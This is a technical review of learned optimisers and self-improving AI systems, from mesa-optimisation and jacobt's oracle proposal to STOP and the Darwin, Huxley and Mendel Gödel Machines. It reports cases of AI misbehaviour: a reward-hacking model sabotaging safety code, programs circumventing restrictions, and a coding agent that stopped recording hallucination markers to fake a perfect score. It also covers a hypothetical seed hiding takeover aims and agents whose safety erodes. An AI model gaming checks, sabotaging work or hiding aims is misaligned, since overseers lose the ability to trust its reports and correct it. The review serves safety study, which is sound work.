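AlphaZero's search is ordinary code, and anyone can read what it maximises. Training might also produce a network that does its own search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Its objective would be somewhere in its weights and might differ from the one people trained it on.

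The argument that training favours learned optimisers goes roughly as follows:

1. If the training tasks vary enough, a system can't do well by storing answers, because it keeps meeting new problems.
2. A general search procedure can handle many kinds of problem and takes up less of the network than a separate method for each. If training favours compact solutions, it favours the general procedure.
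3. Searching often means solving smaller problems on the way to a large one. A procedure that accepts any goal can be used again for each part.
4. Training rewards behaviour. An objective that leads to the right behaviour on the training tasks survives, even if it is the wrong objective.

Trying complete plans one by one would be far too slow, but a system can guide its search with heuristics. It can generate these by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. For example, if a warehouse robot ignores the shelves, its shortest route to any point is a straight line. The length of that line helps the robot choose which real routes to explore first, whatever the destination.

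Heuristics like this depend more on the surroundings than on the goal, which is partly why the argument is worrying. Everything a system has learned about getting around the warehouse would be as useful for a wrong goal as for the right one. With a wrong goal, the system would competently do something nobody wanted, which can be more harmful than KataGo's blunders.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the difference between the two kinds of failure. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but pursued the wrong target, running to the right and often missing the coin. The experiment doesn't show that the program was searching, since a simple habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour.

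### Objections and evidence

The second step, about compact solutions, is the most doubtful. Standard training, like AlphaZero's loss, penalizes large weights, and a network with small weights doesn't necessarily run a short program. Some researchers think small weights and short programs are closely related, but there is no general proof. Sceptics also point out that developers usually can't shrink a large language model to a small fraction of its size without seriously reducing its performance. They would expect this to be easier if most of the model's ability came from one compact procedure.

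Search also takes many steps, and a network such as BT4 has only 15 layers. The networks that play at grandmaster level without explicit search may simply have very good heuristics. The limited number of layers is a weaker objection for networks that repeatedly process their own output, and for language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Researchers have found some look-ahead inside trained networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network that chooses a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple program could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move.

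*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network formed internal plans for where it would go and where it would push each box. It extended and revised these plans over several steps, and the researchers could change what it did by editing them. Its designers had not programmed it to plan, but they had given it a structure that repeats its computation at every move.

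Both results support the claim that training can produce search. They are much weaker evidence about general-purpose search, because each network played only one game and nobody showed that it could pursue a different goal. Neither network had an objective that conflicted with its training.

Evidence about unwanted objectives comes mainly from language models. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

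It seems more likely that the model had learned to behave like an assistant that breaks rules than that it had acquired a harmful objective that it pursued in new situations. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. That instruction should have had less effect on a model that was simply searching for ways to get reward. A model that has learned to behave like a rule-breaking assistant is dangerous even without an internal search.

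## Optimisers for checkable problems that are applied to themselves

In May 2012 or earlier, the LessWrong user jacobt proposed a design for an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, in *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*. The designer would write the objective in ordinary code, limit it to problems whose answers a computer can check, and make improving the program one of those problems. Training, by contrast, can produce a network whose objective nobody chose or can read.

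### How the proposed loop works

The system has four parts: a set of sample problems, an optimiser that tries to solve them, a scorer that rates optimisers, and a loop that looks for better ones. Only the optimiser can change. People write the first version, called the seed, and can propose later changes, which have to pass the same test as changes the loop finds.

Every problem comes with a checker, a short program that scores an answer from 0 to 1. In jacobt's example, the optimiser has to pick some of the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 so that they add up to zero. Finding such a set takes some search, but checking one only requires adding up its numbers. The optimiser also loses points for every step it takes. At a millionth of a point per step, a perfect answer found after 200,000 steps scores 0.8, so finding the same answer in fewer steps raises the score.

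The scorer runs an optimiser on all the sample problems and calculates

score = (total points − 0.1 × length in bits) / number of problems,

where the length is that of the optimiser's compressed code and a negative result counts as zero. The loop then works as follows:

1. It asks the current optimiser to write an optimiser with a high score, and allows it a million steps.
2. If the optimiser returns a candidate, the loop runs the scorer on it.
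3. If the candidate scores higher than the current optimiser, it becomes the current optimiser, and the loop returns to step 1.
4. Otherwise, the loop doubles the number of steps and asks again.

Suppose there are 1,000 sample problems, and the current optimiser has 2,000 bits and earns 600 points. Its score is (600 − 200)/1,000, or 0.40. With a million steps, the optimiser returns nothing. With two million, it returns a version that stores the answers to 50 problems it used to fail. This version earns 650 points but has 4,000 bits, so its score is 0.25 and the loop rejects it. With four million steps, the optimiser returns a version with a better general method, which adds 300 bits and raises the total to 660 points. The score is now 0.43, so the loop accepts the change, and the new optimiser searches for its own replacement.

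If each problem takes 200,000 steps, scoring one candidate takes 200 million, which is 50 times what the optimiser had available. It must therefore have evaluated the candidate with less computation, perhaps by trying it on ten problems. Jacobt argued that the loop would eventually find any better optimiser that exists, by brute force if necessary. But there are about 10^90 possible 300-bit strings, so in practice the seed needs good heuristics for writing programs.

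### The complexity penalty

The length penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, or doing well on the sample problems by adapting to their details. jacobt pointed out that without the penalty, the best optimiser would return the best-known answer to each sample problem. With a penalty of 0.1 points per bit, storing a 40-bit answer loses four points and gains at most one. A 300-bit general method loses 30 points but can gain points on hundreds of problems. Storing an answer shorter than ten bits may still raise the score, so the sample problems need long answers.

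The right size for the penalty depends on the number of problems. A program of 10,000 bits, about 1,250 characters, loses 1,000 points. With 1,000 sample problems, it would score zero even if it solved them all perfectly, while with a million problems the penalty would lower a perfect score by only 0.1%. Jacobt didn't know what value would work and suggested testing optimisers on problems withheld from the sample.

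Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, proved a result that supports penalising length. Suppose the n sample tasks are independent draws from the same source as future tasks, and consider every program of up to l bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, each program's average score on the sample is within

ε = √((l ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n)

of its expected score on a new task. The margin grows with l because there are more long programs than short ones, and so more chances for one of them to do well by luck.

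A margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 139,000 sample tasks for programs of up to 2,000 bits, and about 278,000 for programs of up to 4,000 bits. With only 1,000 tasks, the margin exceeds 1 in both cases, which makes the bound uninformative because scores lie between 0 and 1. The bound is worst-case, so a real optimiser may generalise much better. It applies only to tasks from the same source as the sample.

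### The case for safety

Jacobt's argument for safety depends on a narrow objective. The scorer counts points, steps and code length, and doesn't refer to people, resources or anything else outside the problems. Unlike a Gödel machine, which may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, jacobt's loop accepts a change only if the score rises immediately. An optimiser therefore gets no credit for an answer that would help its successors obtain more computing power.

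Jacobt compared the optimiser to a person in a locked room who earns a reward for each problem they solve. One of the problems is to design their successor, who will start work only after the person has died. The person therefore has good reason to design a successor that solves problems well, but would gain nothing by giving it a hidden plan.

The scorer might also have a bug that an optimiser could exploit to get a higher score. Jacobt proposed disconnecting the system from the internet while it runs, and expected that the worst result would then be a bad answer.

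### Objections and replies

Readers pointed out that failing to think of a loophole in an informal description is far from proving that none exists. Jacobt agreed that the idea needed more discussion, and the post warns readers not to try it. The objection shows that the argument isn't a proof, but it doesn't identify a particular danger.

A more specific worry was that the seed might already have to be creative, and a program that can invent better optimisers may also be able to work out who is asking the questions and why. Jacobt replied that the scorer gives no points for this. But one critic asked what would happen if the seed were a simulated human mind that knew about the experiment and wanted to take over the world. It could solve the problems well to survive the test, and pass its aims on to its successor. The argument for safety therefore depends on the seed as well as the scorer.

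Jacobt answered that people should write a seed that, like most machine-learning programs, has no aims about the outside world. The critic doubted that such programs could drive this kind of self-improvement. Language models have since shown that they can, at least to a limited extent. This only partly supports jacobt, because nobody writes a language model's aims by hand.

Evolution is another counterexample. It selected our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, yet people plan for the distant future and care about things that played no part in that selection, such as souls in heaven. One reader replied that a complicated skill such as escaping from a computer is unlikely to develop if none of the steps towards it improves the score. That is plausible for a skill that develops separately, but less so if escaping requires the same general planning ability as solving the problems.

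Jacobt conceded that aims might drift, but thought that solving the problems was a simple aim and that programs with this aim would do well. The complexity penalty weakens this reply because it directly rewards short programs, so it may favour a learned optimiser with one compact planner over a collection of special methods.

The penalty also doesn't exclude all unnecessary code. In the earlier example, the accepted change added 300 bits and earned 60 points. If 100 of those bits had done something unrelated to the problems, the loop would still have accepted the change, because the score would still have risen. A later change might remove the extra code, but the loop doesn't guarantee this.

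Using an answer can also have effects that the checker doesn't measure. If someone asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a protein, the checker can measure the binding but may not detect that the molecule damages the liver. One critic described how to build a goal-directed AI out of narrow questions. A user first asks for a model that predicts observations of the world, then for a plan that achieves some goal according to the model. A computer can check both answers, but whoever carries out the plan is using the optimiser's full ability to act on the world.

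Jacobt thought deliberate misuse was the greatest danger and wanted a private project to develop the system. Another reader suggested asking only abstract mathematical questions that reveal nothing about the world, and resetting the system after each one. This would be much safer, but it would rule out protein folding and hardware design, which were among the main uses jacobt had in mind.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

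STOP has a similar structure, but a language model proposes the changes. An improver I is a program that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). The seed improver asks the model for several better versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest score. The score of an improver is the average score of the solutions it produces on the sample tasks:

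û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)).

An improver is also a program with a score, so it can work on its own code. Each round applies the latest improver to itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

Jacobt's optimiser has to write its replacement without seeing its own code, whereas STOP's improver starts from its own code. STOP has no length penalty and guards against overfitting by hiding the sample tasks when the model revises the improver. It also has no acceptance test outside the improver. Whatever one improver returns becomes the next improver, so damage to the part that selects candidates can carry over into later rounds.

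Zelikman and colleagues first used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden subset of ten bits determines the label of each string of bits, some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement in five runs. GPT-4 proposed several known search heuristics, including keeping a list of the best solutions and developing each one further.

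The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five new tasks without changing it further. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | Initial solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (logic puzzles) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
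| Maxcut (dividing a network) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver had learned something useful beyond the first puzzle, although the new tasks were also small algorithmic problems with automatic scoring. The test doesn't show that the improver got better at improving itself, and Zelikman and colleagues noted that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at that one.

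Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, the seed improver started at 65% on the parity puzzle, above GPT-4's 61%, but the average score then fell. Only 3 of the 25 runs gained at least three percentage points. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. In one case, the new improver replaced strings in random lines of code, which did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improver because it was longer. Some faulty improvers returned the original solution, which ended progress. With Mixtral, the score fell more slowly because most of the changes were small and harmless.

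*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Xue and Yang, 2026) later found a similar dependence on the model. Letting the model design its own process worked better than more structured methods with a strong model, but worse with a medium one.

Zelikman and colleagues also found that a small share of the programs in their experiments tried to get around restrictions or exploited mistakes in the scoring.

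### Does a better improver carry over?

Most later systems have also kept to checkable problems. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% worked towards a target that a machine can check automatically.

Researchers can test whether an improver has become better by giving the old and new versions identical copies of a program and the same budget, then comparing the results. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improver had run this test. They classified the result of one of the four, STOP, as mixed. In another, the MetaRSI system's updated improver raised a program's score by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original.

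In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an improver carries over to a very different subject. Their system developed improvers on two tasks, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, then used them to write programs that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, the median gain in accuracy was 0.63, compared with zero for the initial improver. An improver from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of variants, also produced no gain, even though the researchers had adapted that system to the earlier tasks.

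Chen and colleagues objected that this test transferred the task-solving program along with the improver. A November 2026 revision of *Hyperagents* reports a test that separates the two, in which the improver alone produced a gain of 0.62. This is good evidence of transfer, but the size of the gain is misleading. The initial program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format. When the improvers could also keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.64 and the initial one 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

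Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, got a less encouraging result. Their system, AIDE², rewrote a research agent, and the improved agents did better than the original on four benchmarks that were not used to select them. The researchers then let one of the improved agents direct the rewriting, a job previously done by a human-designed agent. Over three runs each from the same starting point, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final score in about half as many steps, but the researchers considered three runs too few to establish a difference.

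In robot navigation, *Improve How You Improve* (2026) reports that later improvers made more effective revisions than earlier ones, both to the initial program and to one that had already been through 50 episodes of improvement. *SelfSearch* (2026) compared complete runs on a programming benchmark and reports that keeping the improver fixed lowered the average success rate by 1.7 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another. Most of what the system achieved therefore did not depend on changing the improver.

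A scaffold that one model has improved may also be a poor starting point for another. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a Gemini model continued to improve scaffolds that Anthropic's Opus had developed. In three of four domains, it ended with a lower score than when it started from the original scaffold. When it also received a memory of earlier problems and repairs, it ended with a higher score in all four. In coding, for example, the final scores were 19.4% from the original scaffold, 18.2% from Opus's scaffold alone and 21.8% from Opus's scaffold with the memory.

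## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In STOP, each improver replaced the one before it, so one bad change could damage every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping its old versions. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. It improves by editing that scaffold, while the language model's weights never change. The system replaces the original Gödel machine's proof requirement with a test on a programming benchmark.

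### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the agent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer.
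3. The agent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to stay in the archive. The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 30% and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10 and B's is 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to develop the weaker agent.

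Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. The system's score on up to 200 of the SWE-bench tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent with independently checked results at the time, solved 51.0% of the same 200. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

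The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a single piece of text. The best SWE-bench agent also checked whether its solution had changed anything besides test files, and tried again if it hadn't. Other changes made an agent produce several solutions and use a language model to pick the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and an estimated $22,000 in model fees.

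Reduced versions of the system show what each part contributed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

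The archive was important because it kept agents that scored lower than their parents. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors were agents of this kind, and a rule that kept only improvements would have rejected both.

The case for recursive self-improvement is weaker. When the initial agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the progress didn't require a better improver. The remaining gain may have come from a better improver, and 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the improver was fixed. However, Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. The reduced versions also cost less than half as much as the full system on SWE-bench, about $10,000 per run.

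### What the scores measure

A benchmark score is a noisy test of whether to accept a change, and choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates the improvement. If 20 agents would each solve half of all possible tasks, and each attempted its own random sample of 60, the best score would average about 62% through luck alone. Luck probably explains part of the reported gain on Polyglot. The best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the initial agent scored about 14% on both.

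SWE-bench Verified has other weaknesses. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI checked also had tests that reject correct solutions. It had picked these problems because models often failed them, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

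These flaws make the absolute scores unreliable, but they distort a comparison between two scaffolds less if both use the same model and tests. An agent could still raise its score by adapting to a faulty test. The o1 model had access to the hidden tests when it proposed improvements, although the agents didn't while solving tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no stored answers.

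Tests with other language models gave mixed results. On SWE-bench, the improved scaffold raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, a scaffold developed with o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points, or about three tasks each. Zhang and colleagues describe both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gains are too small to support that claim convincingly.

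A higher score also doesn't mean that the agent searches less. The better agents generally cost more to run than the initial one, perhaps because some of them write several solutions and choose among them. jacobt's scorer subtracted points for every step of computation, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's score ignores computation. An agent can therefore improve its score by learning where to search or just by searching more.

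### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent good at coding will also be good at improving its own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They therefore judge each agent by its clade, which in biology means an ancestor and all its descendants.

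Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and each of its three children solves 20. Agent B solves 24, but each of its three children solves 33. A's clade has solved 90 of 240 tasks, or 37.5%, and B's has solved 123 of 240, or 51%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which has the higher score and the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

This success rate is an estimate of a quantity called clade metaproductivity, or CMP. If the search ends by choosing the best agent it has found, then

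CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′)],

where T is the current archive, a is the agent to edit next, and U is the share of tasks an agent solves. The maximum runs over every agent a′ in a's clade when the search ends, and E averages over the ways the search might go. The estimate is an average over the clade, whereas the definition refers to its best member. The difference is smaller than it might seem, because the system spends more of its tests on agents that are doing well.

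The system draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random, from a wider range when the clade has few results, and edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. This may not be the clade with the highest success rate so far. The system tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a bad agent early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, it can have about 55 agents. If each agent had to attempt 60 tasks, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

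Wang and colleagues proved that a machine with access to the true CMP could imitate a Gödel machine under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and nothing earned along the way does.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result doesn't depend on when it takes them or what happened before.
- The Gödel machine knows the utility function, and its proofs use up none of its budget.
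- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification takes exactly one unit of it.

In this setting, the machine always holds a parent and a child and has to keep one of them. The CMP of each is the expected final result of keeping it, so the best choice is to keep the one with the higher CMP. Wang and colleagues define the Gödel machine here as the policy that always makes the best choice.

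The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it assumes that proof search requires no computation, although the computation required is what made the original Gödel machine impractical. Nobody has access to the true CMP, and the theorem does not bound the estimate's error. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does evaluate a change by the later changes it leads to, which the original target theorem also took into account.

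The evidence for the estimate is mostly experimental. On SWE-bench, the estimate's correlation with the best score later found among an agent's descendants was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.38. Wang and colleagues left out the results most directly tied to that best score, but they calculated each correlation from a different run, so the correlations cover different agents. For a new agent with no descendants, the estimate equals the agent's own success rate, so it doesn't help.

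The next table compares the methods after up to 800 tests, all starting from the same agent. SICA is an earlier self-improving coding agent that always edits its best version.

| Method | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
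| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The scores of the last two methods differ by about two tasks on each benchmark, which may be luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses much less computing time, partly because it makes better choices and partly because it runs tests and edits independently on each processor, so no processor has to wait for the others.

A longer run of 8,000 tests gives better evidence that the agents improved. With GPT-5 mini as the language model, the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model.

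### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that tells an agent what to improve. People wrote the instructions for o1 with coding in mind, so they are of little use for other work. Outside coding, getting better at a task also doesn't make an agent better at improving its own code. For example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues combined the task-solving program and the improver into one program that can edit all of its own code.

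They tested the system on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The training task was to make the robot walk, and the test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median score of five runs on tasks withheld from the search.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
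| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did much better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine. It also did better than a version whose instructions a person had adapted to each subject, but that difference was not statistically significant. As in the mathematical grading test, part of the gain in paper review came from correcting the format of the answers. On Polyglot, where the original instructions already suited the task, Hyperagents scored 26.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30.7%.

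The improver added a record of every version's scores and a memory for storing its conclusions. It once noted that its latest reviewer accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had gone too far, then wrote stricter criteria. Score records and memory would be useful in almost any subject, which may be why the improver also worked when applied to mathematical grading.

Zhang and colleagues kept the method for choosing parents and the evaluation fixed in their main experiments. In preliminary work, they let the system change how it chooses parents. They acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

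### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but changed the evidence an agent receives before it edits itself. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt at a task alongside one by an agent from another lineage at the same task. The agent can then adapt a useful behavior to its own program without copying the other agent's code.

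Comparisons help because a single failure has many possible explanations. Suppose a failed task depends on five components of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a component at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only two components, the chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in a simplified model. If the two failures have different causes, the comparison can point to the wrong component.

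With an open-weight Qwen model and 200 tests, the new method raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, a difference of only three tasks. On the Polyglot subset, the new method raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%, a difference of about nine tasks.

When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between tasks, the Polyglot score fell to 79.7%. Without the comparison between lines of descent, it fell to 74.6%, which is lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score with neither comparison. This suggests that single runs vary by several points, and they acknowledge that they could run only a few repetitions.

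The tests on other benchmarks are more convincing. The Polyglot scaffold raised the score on a selection of tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 26.7%, and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from 41.7% to 55.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold scored 13.3% and 43.3%, respectively.

### Where the knowledge comes from

These systems find useful changes in a few dozen attempts because the language model has been trained on a great deal of human-written code. A patch of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits long when written out directly, so Levin search would spend one step in every 2^24,000 on it. If a model writes an equally good patch in one attempt out of 20, the patch's length under the model's probabilities is about 4.3 bits. By Achille and Soatto's formula, the difference between the two lengths is what that training has contributed to the search.

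Many of the changes are familiar to programmers, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting it. Eurisko's rewrites of its own control loop always introduced bugs, whereas about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents still worked. The people who wrote the instructions also contributed knowledge by describing how the agent's code was organised, asking for general tools and warning against loops that might never end. The search itself shows which of these plausible changes work with a particular model, which is hard to predict without trying them.

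Progress depends heavily on the underlying model. The initial agent in Wang and colleagues' longer run had only a tool for running commands, yet with GPT-5 mini it solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had solved 50.0% with an older model, after a search that cost $22,000. The two scores come from different selections of tasks, but changing the model seems to have improved performance about as much as the entire search did.

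Like a Gödel machine, the new language-model agents rewrite their own code, including the code they use to make further changes. But none of them proves that a change is useful, and none has the Gödel machine's guarantee of optimality. They also keep earlier versions, so they can recover from a bad change, whereas a Gödel machine replaces its own program and relies on the proof to make recovery unnecessary. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) therefore overstates the resemblance when it describes a feasible Gödel machine as having remained elusive until capable language-model agents arrived.

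### Passing a check without solving the problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its language model. When the record of its work grew long, the model sometimes invented tool use, such as writing that it had run the tests and they had all passed when it had run nothing. The researchers had the agent's code place markers in the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the model copied these markers into its own text, the checking program counted this as an invented result.

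One agent made changes that reduced the model's invented results and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, although the model still invented results. The agent had stopped recording the markers that the checking program used to detect them, despite instructions not to change the markers.

This is the same kind of reward hacking as H59's in Eurisko, which also tampered with the scoring rule's inputs and left the rule itself unchanged. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. It would have been safer still to have the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, record each tool call.

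A search based only on the score would have selected the dishonest agent and generated more agents from it. Researchers noticed the problem in this case because they read the changes that had produced a suspiciously perfect score.

### Safety that declines as an agent improves

An agent can also become less safe without exploiting any fault in a test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined how self-evolving agents change their model, memory, tools and workflow, and found new risks in all four, even in agents built on leading models. Some agents refused harmful requests less reliably as they accumulated memories of past work. Others introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools.

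Suppose a customer-service agent remembers that customers who received refunds gave it high ratings. It may start offering refunds that nobody asked for, because its memories, though accurate, include the ratings but not the company's losses. A customer satisfaction benchmark would show an improvement, so using it as the acceptance test would make the problem worse.

The coding systems have a similar gap, since their benchmarks test whether code works but not whether an agent still refuses to write malicious software. Liu and colleagues did not audit their evolved agents for safety or bias. Zhang and colleagues monitored the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents and found no malicious behaviour, but they did not require each new agent to pass a test for it. Developers could add such a test to the acceptance rule, although agents might then learn to game it, as one agent did with the check for invented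 results.

### Sandboxes, records and limits on change

All these research groups ran their agents in sandboxes. Liu and colleagues gave their agents no network access and read-only access to the host computer's files. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had strict time limits. These measures limit the damage an agent can do during an experiment, but a scaffold with a hidden fault still has that fault when someone later gives it access to a company's systems.

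The archive is useful for safety as well as for search. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad edit can persist through later generations. Because the archive records which agent made each change, researchers who find a harmful edit can identify every descendant that inherited it and return to an earlier version.

Such records help only if people can understand them. Some agents in the Huxley-Gödel Machine saved their changes in files that later changes edited, which produced records of edits to records of edits. Wang and colleagues read some of these files and described them as "mind-bending". Zhang and colleagues also warn in *Hyperagents* that self-improving systems may change faster than people can review them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. Nobody has time to review the changed version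 before it acts unless its operators interrupt the work.

The remaining safeguard is limiting what the system can change. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents, and Hyperagents couldn't alter the final test or see its tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding the test tasks prevents an agent from learning the answers but doesn't stop it from gaming the training score. They also think the fixed components limit progress and suggest making more of them editable, even the evaluation, though an agent that could edit its own evaluation could easily fake its score.

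*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for another limit. When an agent modifies itself, there is a general guarantee that its learning will carry over to new examples only if the capacity of all the versions it could reach has a fixed limit. Capacity is roughly the number of examples a family of programs can fit, whatever the correct answers are.

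Suppose an agent has 1,000 labelled examples and keeps adding storage to itself. Each addition lets it fit a few more examples, which raises its score and makes the change look worthwhile. Eventually it can fit all 1,000 even if the labels are random, so a perfect score is no longer evidence that it will get the next example right. The proposed remedy is a second acceptance test that rejects any change that takes the agent's capacity above a limit based on the amount of data.

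None of these four coding systems has such a limit. They can write Python programs of any length, and their scores don't penalise length as jacobt's did. But the theorem is about the worst case, and an agent that could memorise its benchmark won't necessarily do so. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gains on the 207 tasks it had not used, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench Pro, are evidence that these agents had learned more than the answers to their own tests.

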